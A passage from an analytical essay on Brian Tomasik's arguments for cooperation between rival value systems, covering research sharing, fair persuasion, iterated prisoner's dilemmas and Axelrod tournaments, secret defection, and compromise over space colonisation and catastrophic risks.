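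Bob could also believe 195 but vote 210, which is close to what Tomasik does when he overstates a view. This works if only Bob does it and the others average what they hear. Once Alice suspects him, she has a reason to discount his figure or exaggerate her own. Similarly, readers who know that Tomasik overstates his views can't tell what he really thinks, which is awkward because his wider strategy depends on rivals trusting him.

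People who can't merge their beliefs may still be able to make trades based on them. *Epistemic Trade* describes another Alice and Bob, who respect each other's judgement but have failed to persuade each other about how to avoid infection. Alice believes in masks and thinks handwashing is pointless, but masks are such a burden to her that she wears one properly in only about 70% of the situations she considers dangerous. She finds handwashing easy, while Bob finds it hard and finds masks easy. The paper proposes that each act as if the other's view were true, so that Alice washes her hands and Bob wears a mask. This resembles Ord's moral trade, except that the two sides differ about facts.

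### Research that rivals can read

Tomasik thinks resolving factual disagreements usually benefits both sides, but not always. His example is a terrorist group and the US government settling their disagreement about the best way to build a dirty bomb, which the government might well regret. He had discussed the problem more generally in *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, about seven weeks before *Gains from Trade*.

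For someone working alone who is choosing between two actions, Tomasik calculates the expected value of information as

$$P(\text{switch})\times(\text{gain if she switches}).$$

Research that will only confirm what a person already planned to do has no value to her, at least for that decision. A second group that reads the same results may also change its plans, and because its values differ from hers, its new choice may be worse by her standards than its old one.

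He finds that shared research is more likely to help its author under three conditions: she has more resources than the other readers, they currently favour the opposite policy from hers, and learning more tends to bring everyone's policies closer together. The surprising second condition holds because readers who already oppose her can hardly move further away, so anything that changes their opinion is likely to help. Readers who agree with her for different reasons may learn something that turns them into opponents.

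In his numerical case, each side has an independent 10% chance of switching, so the chance that only the author switches is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, the chance that only the other group does is also 0.09, and the chance that both do is 0.01. He leaves the gains and losses as unspecified positive and negative numbers. Suppose that, by the author's lights, having either group on the better policy instead of the worse one is worth 10 points. If they start out opposed, the expected value is

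$$0.09\times10+0.09\times10+0.01\times(10-10)=1.8.$$

The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Who learns the result | Expected value for the author |
|---|---|
| Only the author | 1.0 |
| The author and an opponent | 1.8 |
| The author and an ally, who switch independently | 0.2 |
| The author and an ally, who always switch together | 2.0 |
| The author and an ally with ten times her resources, who switch independently | −7.0 |

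The last row is close to the position Tomasik feared for his own side, since negative-leaning utilitarians were much poorer than other utilitarians and disagreed with them about colonising space. But the richer group also wants to reduce suffering, so the two groups' conclusions wouldn't be independent. Tomasik couldn't decide whether general research shared between them would help or harm the smaller group.

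The model covers research that changes people's minds about what to do. Research that makes them better at what they already do has nearly the opposite pattern in the short run, because it helps both allies and opponents get what they want. A cheaper way to campaign against factory farming, which both kinds of utilitarian oppose, would be good for both even if they later came into conflict over space.

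When sharing research would hurt its author, rivals might pay her to share it. In Tomasik's example, a piece of research is worth 1,000 dollars to agent B and 10,000 dollars to agent A, but what A does with it costs B 3,000 dollars by B's values. Without payment, B would rather not find out. If A pays 6,000 dollars for the research, each ends up 4,000 dollars ahead, and any price between 2,000 and 10,000 dollars would leave both better off. If A instead gained 3,000 dollars and B lost 10,000, no price would work and B should not share the research. Tomasik's intuition is that such cases are rarer than those where a deal is possible.

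Researchers can seldom charge their rivals for using their work. Tomasik prefers to think of sharing research as help that others will remember and feel more inclined to return. Publishing also shows donors what he has achieved and brings in comments and corrections. Narrow topics such as wild-animal suffering are the safest to publish on, since most people who use the results will share his concerns. He concludes that researchers should share by default unless there is strong reason to think it harmful. He gives little weight to the common-sense rule that sharing is good, because people may not have developed it with minority values in mind.

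*The Philosopher as Moral Activist* (2020) argues for more caution. When serious harm is at stake, philosophers should weigh their confidence in an idea against the consequences of publishing it, both if they are right and if they are wrong. Tomasik could accept this for a dangerous idea, but the reasons he gives for openness are mostly benefits to the author, and they would apply equally to an essay that did great damage to other people.

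### Which kinds of persuasion are fair

Changing people's values looks harder to defend in a compromise than informing them, because if an activist turns a supporter of the death penalty into an opponent, one faction gains exactly what the other loses. But Tomasik says that persuasion can benefit the person persuaded. Someone who wants well-informed views gains from a good argument, as students in a seminar gain from each other's comments.

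He judges a method of persuasion by whether the listener accepts it. Most people welcome evidence, logic and clear thought experiments, which he calls legitimate, but resist deceptive images, ominous music and smears, which he calls underhanded. Two opposing lobby groups that rely on underhanded methods would both do better to move some of their spending to a cause they share. Groups that improve the debate have a reason to continue even if neither gains supporters overall.

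The test depends on what people want before anyone persuades them. Tomasik borrows the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want anyone killed. Asking him after he had taken it would be useless, because he would then approve of the change.

The difficult case is Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans should be slaves without constitutional rights and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. He considers every means of persuasion underhanded, even a sound argument. Tomasik accepts that persuading Joe is "technically" a harm to him, but says that a compromise would still be more than 99% against slavery, because slavery's opponents are so much more powerful. They could also buy Joe's consent to hear their arguments, perhaps with a couple of shirts, and he might be wise to accept while he still has something to trade.

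This reasoning reaches the right answer in an uncomfortable way, because it depends on Joe's side having already lost. If slaveholders had an 80% chance of getting their way, the same reasoning would leave most of slavery in place, and abolitionists who argued with unwilling slaveholders would still be harming them. Enslaved people would count in the bargain only as far as they or their allies had power. The test also gives the most protection to whoever is least willing to listen. It is more useful for identifying campaigns that waste resources than for deciding which ones are justified, and Tomasik doesn't claim that every harm to someone's values is wrong.

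### The dispute over spreading values

On 6 April 2013, according to the bibliography in the EA Forum's *Moral advocacy*, Tomasik published an essay arguing that spreading values is often more important than preventing human extinction. He wrote it mainly from the point of view of a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happiness, although he himself had mixed feelings about preventing extinction.

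Suppose humanity has a probability $P$ of surviving to colonise space, and a fraction $f$ of the people competing to shape that future want what the utilitarian wants. If every other future is nearly worthless to her, the value she can expect is proportional to

$$P\times f.$$

A 1% increase in either factor helps her equally, so she should work on whichever is easier to raise. Almost everyone already wants to avoid extinction, and Tomasik guessed that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to improve the odds by 0.1%. A similar organisation might increase the number of people who share an unusual value by 1% to 10%. A 1% gain takes only 50 converts if 5,000 people already hold the view, but half a million if 50 million do.

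The argument depends on how much she values ordinary futures. If each is worth a fraction $E$ of the ideal one, working on survival becomes about $1+E/f$ times as valuable. Tomasik tried $E=10^{-4}$ and $f=10^{-5}$, which gives 11, and still favoured spreading values. But with $E=10^{-2}$ the factor is about 1,000, so an organisation that could improve the odds of survival by 0.1% would do as much good as one that doubled the number of supporters. The argument therefore applies mainly to people who see little value in the futures most others hope for.

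A donor who once accepted the argument later objected that its inputs come from intuition, because nobody has measured how easily values change or how long the changes last. Someone who has thought about ethics more carefully than 99.9% of humanity still has about seven million equals, and many of them disagree with her. Preventing extinction would leave time for people to find better values.

Christiano (2013) had raised a more basic objection in *Against moral advocacy* on 13 June, ten weeks after Tomasik's essay. He thought it far-fetched that altruists could change long-term social values, but he mainly argued that doing so would not be particularly desirable even if they could. As Baumann later summarised the argument, spreading values is often zero-sum because other groups respond by spreading opposing values. The money is wasted, as when charities for and against gun control cancel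 each other out.

Tomasik seems not to have connected kindness with strategy in this way at first. In *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, a forum discussion of his argument, he wrote that he was "all in favor of being nice", but his reasons were that it suited his personality, made him happy and made others like him, which he called "orthogonal or instrumental". He initially resisted Christiano's arguments but came to find them more persuasive, and he added an undated note to his essay saying that he disagreed with the essay insofar as it encouraged people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. He still approved of using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about. *Gains from Trade*, which names Christiano as an influence, first appeared six weeks after Christiano's post.

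The institute's circle didn't give up moral advocacy. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (July 2017), Baumann separates the part of advocacy that helps people reflect from the part that only promotes the advocate's values, and says only the second is a problem for cooperation. He also argues that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, and that groups can follow their own priorities first and compromise later, as parties do in a parliament. But he goes too far in claiming that even pure promotion is positive-sum unless the two sides' values are completely opposed. Tomasik's paperclip and staple maximisers don't mind each other's products, yet each convert to staples could still leave less metal for paperclips.

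Later work has strengthened the case for paying attention to values but has not settled whether campaigning for them is cooperative. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that altruists should focus exclusively on existential risk if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but finds inadequate reason to expect such a divide. It recommends also trying to influence the values, institutions and distributions of power that this century might lock in.

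A movement advised to compromise is still tempted to campaign first, because it can demand better terms if it recruits more supporters before signing an agreement. Tomasik hoped the wild-animal movement would do this. Recruiting by legitimate persuasion at least gives listeners something they want, even if it also weakens a rival's position.

A reader who commented on Baumann's post proposed a practical way to avoid crossing the line. Instead of "Why you should care about s-risks" (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), a writer could publish "Arguments for and against caring about s-risks" and ask readers what was missing. The reader didn't think this was right in every situation, saying that a Black person in the nineteenth century, for example, had no duty to write careful arguments for and against racism.

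## Being nice when there is no agreement

A campaigner who gives up smears and relies on honest argument makes a concession to rivals who have promised nothing in return. In the wildlife bargain that Tomasik imagined, both sides accepted a guaranteed 60 points because fighting was worth only 50. But most groups with different values never negotiate, even though they meet at the same conferences, apply to the same donors and read each other's essays.

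Tomasik gives his advice for these cases in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, which he began in 2014 and revised until 2017. His rule for being nice is to help another value system significantly whenever we can do so with little sacrifice, and to avoid harming it significantly when this means giving up only a small benefit. The rule applies more strongly to more powerful value systems. But if the groups that champion a value system "are defecting against you, then stop helping it", he writes.

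He intends the rule even for people who don't care at all about the other group's goals. He calls his arguments for it weak and relies on having several of them.

### The Emacs and Vi clubs

Emacs and Vi are text-editing programs whose users have feuded for decades. In Tomasik's example, an Emacs club and a Vi club will each have a booth at a university's fair for altruists. Each club thinks the other's program harms the world. Somebody also has to publicise the fair, set up the tables and provide refreshments, so the Emacs club must decide whether to spend its time on this general work or on its own booth.

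An hour of general work brings in 10 email signups for Emacs and 10 for Vi, while an hour on the booth brings in 15 for Emacs and none for Vi. The Emacs club counts each Vi signup as a loss worth half an Emacs signup, so it scores the general work at 10 − 5 = 5 and the booth at 15. On a simple comparison of cost-effectiveness, the club should work on the booth.

The Vi club faces the same choice and feels the same way about Emacs. The table gives the result for each combination, with Emacs first.

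| | Signups | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both help with the fair | 20, 20 | 10, 10 |
| Only Emacs helps | 10, 25 | −2.5, 20 |
| Only Vi helps | 25, 10 | 20, −2.5 |
| Neither helps | 15, 15 | 7.5, 7.5 |

When only Emacs helps, for instance, its utility is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5. Whatever the other club does, a club scores 10 points more by working on its own booth. If both do so, each gets 7.5 instead of the 10 it would get if both helped, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Tomasik points out that the signups are also a prisoner's dilemma, so the clubs would have this problem even if they didn't dislike each other.

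With the same numbers, a club that helps gives up 10 points and raises its rival's score by 12.5. By Tomasik's rule, this is a doubtful case for being nice, since the club loses nearly as much as its rival gains.

### When the fair comes round again

Tomasik asks how the Vi club will react next year if the Emacs club defects this year. He leaves the question there, but his numbers are enough for an answer. Suppose each club helps until the other fails to, and then never helps again. Let $\delta$ be the chance, after each fair, that there will be another. A club that always helps can expect a total of $10/(1-\delta)$. A club that defects gets 20 once and 7.5 at every later fair, so helping is at least as good when

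$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 20+\frac{7.5\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{10}{12.5}=0.8.$$

With an 80% chance of another fair each time, the clubs can expect five fairs in all. If they cared only about their own signups, a 50% chance would be enough, so their dislike of each other makes cooperation much harder. If each counted a rival signup as three quarters of a loss, they would need a 91% chance. If they counted it as a full loss, their interests would be exactly opposed, and helping would gain them nothing however often they met.

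Permanent retaliation is harsher than what Tomasik recommends, which is to stop being nice until the other side cooperates again. But the threshold is the same for tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Against tit for tat, a club that defects once and then makes amends saves 10 points at this fair and loses 12.5 at the next, so honesty is the better choice only if the next fair has at least an 80% chance of happening. In a game like this, the threshold is the number of points a club gives up by helping divided by the number its rival gains. That is a good reason for Tomasik to limit niceness to cases where it requires only a small sacrifice. If helping took 1 point and gave the rival 12.5, it would be worthwhile with only an 8% chance of meeting again.

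These thresholds assume that each club is sure the other will return its help. If the Emacs club thinks the Vi club is equally likely to return its help or never help, it needs a chance of about 89%, or nine expected fairs.

Doubts of this kind affect cooperation in experiments. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled the choices of 2,415 people from 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, most of which used repeated games that ended at random. People cooperated more when cooperation could last in theory, but this was not enough to make most of them cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for someone unsure of their partner. People also cooperated less when the temptation to defect was larger relative to what the two players could gain by cooperating. This ratio is 4 in the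 Emacs and Vi game, while the highest in any of the pooled studies was 2.57. Real clubs in this position would probably cooperate less than the threshold suggests.

Two movements that meet once a year would also need practice at cooperating, and they get very little. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a repeated game with much milder temptations to defect. If the chance of another round rose from about 10% to about 90%, cooperation would rise only from 49% to 62% among people playing their first repeated game, but from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth.

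### Axelrod's tournaments and what came after

Tomasik cites *The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, for the claim that repeated play tends to produce cooperation. Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, two programs that cooperated got 3 points each and two that defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63, and tit for tat won both. Axelrod attributed its success partly to being nice, which he defined as never defecting first, and partly to its readiness to retaliate and to forgive. Tomasik's rule has all three features.

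For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the original programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the time. An entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so with different luck Axelrod might have drawn his lessons from another program. The other entries also favored tit for tat, because many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate well with it.

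Tit for tat's best-known weakness is that it can't correct a mistake. If one of two players using it defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. In the Emacs and Vi game, each club would then average 8.75 points instead of 10, and a second accident could leave both stuck at 7.5. With permanent retaliation, a single accident would leave them stuck there.

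When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of coming out wrong, average cooperation in the tournament fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. That program mostly plays like tit for tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation. Every 25 turns it checks whether its opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting.

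One remedy for accidents is to forgive some defections at random. The Emacs and Vi clubs could forgive only a few. Even if they were certain to meet again, if one club forgave more than one defection in five, the other would gain by defecting, because its expected loss would fall from 12.5 points to less than the 10 points saved. People can do better by asking what happened. A suffering reducer who thinks a rival group has defected should probably find out whether it meant to before she withdraws her help.

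Cooperation within a group can also come at the expense of everyone outside it. Knight and colleagues ran another tournament with 272 programs, in which the best of Axelrod's original entries, again Borufsen's, came only sixteenth. Most of the programs above it had learned to play through automated training. They cooperated with each other and seemed to exploit weaker opponents. In 2004, a team from Southampton University won an anniversary tournament by entering 60 programs that could recognise each other and sacrifice points to help one of the group. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, report that the team's programs took the top three places.

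Glynatsi and Knight also simulated thousands of tournaments in which matches could end after any turn. Programs that mostly defected dominated once the chance of ending reached about 10%. With Axelrod's payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperating at least as good as defecting when the chance of another round is at least 50%. So defectors were winning in conditions where two reciprocators would have had good reason to cooperate, presumably because many of the defectors' opponents didn't retaliate effectively.

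Purely extortionate strategies have done less well. They can force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, so that the extortionist always comes out ahead in that match. But *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), which compared 195 strategies, found that they typically did poorly over whole tournaments. No single strategy was best. The results supported Axelrod's advice to be nice when games are long or free of errors, and also supported generosity where errors are common. They did not support his warnings against envy and cleverness. Strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the others around them.

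A strategy can be both friendly and hard to exploit. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for strategies that cooperate with their own kind but never let an opponent end up ahead in the long run. A tiny fraction of the strategies that remember three rounds do both.

Most of this work doesn't undermine Tomasik's rule, because he tells people to stop helping those who take advantage of them. But the tournaments weaken the idea that one simple policy works everywhere. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalyzed Axelrod's first tournament, along with some later data, and concluded that tit for tat's performance depends on the tournament's design, its payoffs and how success is defined. Tomasik himself warns that real situations rarely match the game exactly.

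### Gratitude and reputation

Tomasik argues that humans feel gratitude and indebtedness towards those who have helped them, often when repaying brings no further benefit. They can therefore return a favour without calculating the chance of dealing with the helper again. These feelings make them trustworthy, just as a hot temper makes a threat believable. He makes an exception for people known to betray others, since helping them only encourages further betrayal.

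This is a good reason to expect more cooperation from people than from Axelrod's programs, but it applies less clearly to movements. A charity's director may feel grateful for a rival's help, but her successor may not know about it, and her donors may want their money spent only on their own cause.

Through reputation, people who weren't involved in a favour can also reward it. Tomasik wants others to describe him as fair-minded and willing to help value systems he doesn't share. Suppose an organisation, on the same terms as the clubs, saves 10 points by refusing to help, and later needs help worth 12.5 points from a stranger. If the stranger turns away only those he knows to be unhelpful, the organisation gains by refusing unless there is at least an 80% chance that he has heard about it. News of refusals has to spread reliably to protect favours that take this much effort, though a rumour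 may be enough for those that take little.

Following Tomasik's advice to stop helping defectors can damage the reputation it is supposed to build, because an onlooker may see only that someone has refused to help. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, describes a dilemma when people judge each other by a simple count of past help. Refusing to help defectors lowers a person's standing, but continuing to help them erodes cooperation. In his own model, cooperation was almost complete when individuals could choose whom to help instead of meeting at random.

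Another solution is for onlookers to use a better standard. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, modelled a norm under which refusing to help a bad individual earns a good reputation and helping one earns a bad reputation. This norm emerged in their simulations and sustained cooperation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that a community needs shared rules for how to treat people and how to judge their actions. Effective altruists and their rivals may not share such rules, so a group that withdraws its help should publicly explain why.

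### Norms, common sense and doubt

Tomasik also appeals to common sense. Parents and kindergarten teachers tell children to help others when it is easy to do so, and most adults agree. This gives some support to being nice in general, but few teachers tell children to be kindest to the strongest, so it doesn't support the part of Tomasik's rule that favours powerful value systems because they can do more in return.

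He argues that good behaviour spreads through norms. Society would be better by almost anyone's values if everyone helped other value systems when this took little sacrifice, and each person who does so makes it more normal. As evidence, he cites the many reluctant states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s and 1990s, as going without nuclear weapons became the norm. The example shows that norms can influence governments. But these states were also changing their systems of government, often becoming democracies, so it doesn't show how much the norm contributed to their decision to join. It also doesn't show whether a few altruists could affect a norm through their conduct.

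The same argument applies on a larger scale to encouraging global cooperation. If tolerance between small groups contributes to peace between nations, it might help bring about a future with much less suffering and more of what other people want. Tomasik accepts that one person's contribution would be tiny but argues that the stakes are large enough to justify it. Nobody has measured the chance of making a difference.

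The last two earthly reasons don't depend on how anyone reacts. A utilitarian cares about other people's wellbeing, or about whether they get what they want, so acting against their deepest values is directly bad by utilitarian standards. Tomasik says this argument is strongest for preference utilitarians who think it bad to frustrate people's wishes even if those people never find out. But he doesn't think it settles the matter, because animals and future generations vastly outnumber the people now alive.

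Moral uncertainty is doubt about which values to hold. As with factual beliefs, we would have had other people's values if we had grown up in their place, and we may yet come to share some of them. Tomasik therefore treats other people's moral views as some evidence of what he would believe after ideal reflection. Similarly, a friend's love of opera may suggest that we would enjoy it if we gave it a chance. This reasoning doesn't require moral facts, so it need not conflict with his claim in *Gains from Trade* that values, unlike facts, simply differ between people. Tomasik says his case doesn't need the argument from moral uncertainty, which just adds "some additional oomph".

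### When no one is watching

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail in the same circumstances. But Tomasik recognises that most of his better arguments work only if others can see what we do.

| Reason to be nice | Does it still apply in secret? |
|---|---|
| Repeated play | No, since nobody can respond to what they don't know about |
| Gratitude | No |
| Reputation | No |
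| Norms | No, since the example has to influence others |
| Global cooperation | No, for the same reason |
| Common sense | Partly, since most people's rule covers private conduct |
| Utilitarianism | Partly, for those who count wishes that people never learn were frustrated |
| Moral uncertainty | Yes |

A ninth reason, superrationality, is Oesterheld's later addition, and it too applies in secret.

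Suppose a suffering reducer sits on a grant committee. She could quietly mark down every good application that would mainly serve other people's values, and she believes no one would suspect her. Tomasik argues that she shouldn't, mainly because she may be wrong about going undetected. One slip could ruin her reputation, and her attitude might show in ways she doesn't notice.

This reason is stronger the more someone stands to lose by cheating. Suppose the Emacs club could pretend to have spent its time on general work, and each fair had a 90% chance of being followed by another. On average, there would be nine more fairs. If the Vi club found out and stopped cooperating, the Emacs club would lose 2.5 points at each, or 22.5 in total. Cheating gains it 10 points, so only a chance of discovery above 44% would deter it. If discovery would also end equally valuable cooperation with four other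 groups, a 9% chance would be enough. Most of the deterrent then comes from third parties, so it is strongest for people who belong to a close community.

In *Why honesty is a good policy*, a companion essay from Reducing Suffering, Tomasik adds that altruists have more to lose than most, because an advocate who commits a crime may disgrace a whole movement as well as risk punishment. Electronic records make old secrets harder to keep. He also speculates that accurate lie detectors may one day let people ask about lies told long ago, though he puts this in an appendix so that his case doesn't seem to rest on it.

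He does mention that many people who thought they would never get caught were wrong. This is true, but we hear only about the ones who got caught, so their number is weak evidence of how often cheats succeed.

Tomasik also argues that it is best "to actually be someone who wants to help" other value systems, whether or not they find out. Someone who recalculates whether to keep each promise is hard to trust when the stakes are high, because others can guess that she will break her word if the calculation favours it. In the honesty essay, he quotes a friend's advice that utilitarians should become virtue ethicists, meaning people who judge conduct by character, and finds "a deep insight" in it, though he doesn't think it strictly true. This partly answers Ord's worry that a utilitarian should break any deal that nobody can enforce, because a person with a settled character doesn't look for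 exceptions.

However, this reply doesn't show that each secret act of cooperation does any good, even if having a cooperative character is the best policy overall. If the grant-giver could be certain that nobody would ever know, and that one exception wouldn't change her character, the benefits of being trusted would give her no reason to hold back. Tomasik concedes that his view may contain a little faith. He supports it by asking why ideas such as karma and the Golden Rule would be so widespread if following them were a bad way to succeed.

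The same reasoning could defend dishonesty. In "Why does lying persist?", a section of the honesty essay, Tomasik considers the objection that lying is very common, both in people and in animals such as the mimic octopus, so it must benefit liars. He replies that honesty does better when people meet repeatedly, can check what others say and value truthfulness highly. He adds that honesty matters more to people trying to improve the world, since they have to persuade others. He admits that his answer is incomplete. Each of these conditions concerns being believed or found out, so none of them applies to a decision that will stay secret.

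His best remaining argument is that people who feel sure a secret harm is justified are often wrong. Reducing Suffering recommends treating other people's opposition as a guard rail against acting too soon. The grant-giver may have misjudged which projects cause suffering, and secrecy would prevent anyone from correcting her. The argument applies whether or not anyone is watching, though it has little force when the disagreement really is about values.

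Tomasik calls his resulting rule a weak ethical injunction. He considers it less strict than the rules against lying and stealing, because almost any action conflicts with somebody's values. The rule also leaves people free to stop cooperating, as long as they don't make a special effort to hide that they have stopped.

### When niceness fails

Tomasik accepts that nice people sometimes lose. The other side may cheat and get away with it, or the two sides may not meet often enough for retaliation to matter. He still recommends starting with a friendly gesture, since a group that expects hostility may provoke it. He also believes, without offering evidence, that governments and the media increasingly reward niceness and that people are by nature more selfish than is good for them in the modern world.

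Tomasik's main example of niceness failing is Barack Obama, who he says made repeated concessions to Republicans and got nothing for them. If niceness keeps failing, Tomasik writes, "one has to go on the offensive instead". He thinks people with popular positions often do well to stand firm, but this is of little use to suffering reducers, whose position is unpopular.

The example may also not be a prisoner's dilemma, because an opposition party that gains votes when the government achieves nothing may prefer deadlock to cooperation. Retaliation would then only give the party more of what it wants, so before responding to a defection, it helps to check whether the other side would gain anything from cooperating.

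Dilemmas with many players are harder still. Suppose ten groups share a fair, and each group that helps loses 10 points and gives every other group 2. If all ten help, each gains 18 − 10 = 8. If one shirks, it gains 18 and the other nine gain 6 each. They can punish the shirker by refusing to organise any more fairs, but then they lose those 6 points as well. They would lose much less by denying the shirker a booth. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of such models, the economist Wolitzky (2022) stresses that how far cooperation can extend depends on who interacts with whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Tomasik's advice to stop helping defectors works best where a group can withhold help from one party without withdrawing it from the rest, as at the fair.

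Even successful cooperation takes effort. The two sides have to negotiate, check that each has done its part and work out whether a concession would have happened without the deal. A favour from a business partner is easy to recognise, and the partner probably wouldn't have done it for nothing. The effects of a policy change at a large organisation are spread out and hard to measure, and the organisation may have been planning the change anyway. Ord later called this last problem counterfactual trust. Tomasik says that for small favours, the effort may outweigh the gains.

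### How nice to be

In an ideal world, it would be easy to decide how much to help others. Suppose we lose $C$ by doing a favour that gives someone else a larger benefit $B$. If they could always compensate us, they could make up our loss and share the surplus, $B-C$, with us. Everyone should then do whatever produces the largest total surplus, regardless of whose values it served.

Tomasik rejects this as a general rule because repayment is unreliable. The other side may cheat, or may not notice what we did. If it repays our cost plus half the surplus, but does so only with probability $r$, we break even when

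$$r=\frac{2C}{B+C}.$$

The table shows what this means for a favour worth 12.5 points to the other side.

| Cost to the helper | Repayment | Chance of repayment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.75 | 15% |
| 5 | 8.75 | 57% |
| 10 | 11.25 | 89% |
| 12 | 12.25 | 98% |

All four favours help the recipient more than they set back the giver, but the one that requires the largest sacrifice makes sense only between parties who trust each other almost completely. The one that requires the smallest is worth doing for near strangers. Tomasik doesn't say exactly where to draw the line. He thinks it depends on the situation, on what people expect and on how well they can enforce cooperation, and he suggests looking at how people decide in practice.

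Tomasik notes that people are less likely to repay a favour if they assume the helper believes in their cause. For example, a suffering reducer who drops her opposition to space colonisation may get no credit from its supporters unless she tells them she still has grave doubts about it.

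## What the outlook advised on extinction, space and the AI race

Tomasik ends *Reasons to Be Nice*, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, by proposing a compromise over space colonisation. Suffering reducers should accept other people's ambition to colonise space, as long as the colonisers work harder to reduce the suffering it causes. The colonisers should focus more on making colonisation humane and well governed than on making it likely. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) likewise recommends reducing the danger of vast suffering without opposing "others' spacefaring dreams".

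A small movement that fears colonisation gives up very little by not opposing it, because it can hardly prevent it. The request therefore fits his rule for being nice, which calls only for small sacrifices, even if it seems a lot to ask. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of colonising space, and an all-out campaign could lower this to 49.9%. The campaign would reduce expected suffering by one part in 500. If friendly colonisers would adopt safeguards that reduced it by one part in 100, dropping the campaign would prevent five times as much suffering as pursuing it. A movement strong enough to lower the chance to 40% should insist on safeguards that prevent at least a fifth of the suffering.

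The timing favours the colonisers, because suffering reducers make their concession now and may have to wait centuries for the colonisers to make theirs. By then the colonisers may not need anyone's goodwill. Tomasik's usual remedy is to stop helping people who defect, but that would be useless once the ships had left, so suffering reducers have good reason to press for safeguards early.

### Why a negative utilitarian might want to prevent disasters

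In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts, Tomasik argued in 2013 that even a pure negative utilitarian may have reason to prevent disasters. Someone who fears that humanity will fill the galaxy with suffering might welcome extinction, but he expected most disasters to leave survivors. He thought AGI was the only known technology highly likely to kill everyone, and an AGI that did so would probably colonise space itself.

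Tomasik then argued that a nuclear war, pandemic or financial collapse would make further wars more likely among the survivors. Countries at war spend heavily on new technology, take risks to get it before their enemies do, and find it hard to cooperate. The first AGI would then probably be built in a reckless race, and the winner would have little time or inclination to include anyone else's values or to protect suffering subroutines. Tomasik guessed that such a future might be worse than a slow and cautious one by 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000%. He put the chance that our own efforts decide whether the world avoids the race at over a third, but did not explain how he reached that figure.

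His evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. It took a world war to bring about the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people and cost about 26 billion dollars at 2013 prices. India built its weapons after a conflict with China, and Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971. These cases show that war can drive a country to develop a dangerous technology, but not how often it does, because he looks only at countries that started a weapons programme and not at the many wars that led to none.

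Tomasik also argued that the present is unusually humane by historical standards, so a disaster that sent civilisation back to an earlier stage would be a "roll of the dice" and might produce something much worse, such as an advanced dictatorship in place of today's democracies. He thought survivors would probably rebuild, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that they could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. If no humans survived, he gave perhaps a 10% chance that another species would evolve to colonise space. He thought bonobos might be kinder colonisers than humans, but he expected most replacements to be less compassionate, since humans value compassion unusually highly.

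Tomasik took the opposite possibility seriously, because people who have suffered badly often care most about suffering, and a common danger can unite enemies. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp made peace when they had to solve a problem together. The Second World War led to the creation of the United Nations. But he thought wars more often lead to other wars, and pointed out that the Second World War would not have happened without the First.

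Even on this argument, he preferred promoting cooperation directly to preventing disasters, because it had a shorter and more certain connection to the outcome he wanted. He also excluded disaster shelters and space colonies meant to help humanity recover, because they would keep alive people who might later colonise space without preventing the chaos after a disaster.

### The reversal of July 2015

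In the note he added to the essay on 20 July 2015, Tomasik withdrew his support for reducing extinction risks other than AGI. He now thought that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, had a significant chance of killing everyone, compared with their chance of only causing mayhem. He made an exception for AGI because he thought most AGIs would spread suffering through the galaxy whether or not humans survived.

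A simple model, which isn't in the essay, makes the calculation explicit. Let $e$ be the share of disasters of some kind that kill everyone, and let $k$ be the proportion by which the others increase expected future suffering. If humans die out, let the suffering to be expected from another species be a fraction $r$ of what humans would have caused. Preventing the disaster then reduces expected suffering if

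$$k(1-e)>e(1-r).$$

Tomasik's essay quotes median estimates from the 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, which appear in the first two columns below. The last two columns are rough arithmetic, with $r$ set at 0.1 to match his guess about other species.

| Disaster | Kills over a million | Kills everyone | Share that kill everyone | Rise in suffering needed to justify prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
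| Natural pandemic | 60% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 1% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 5% | 20% | 22.5% |

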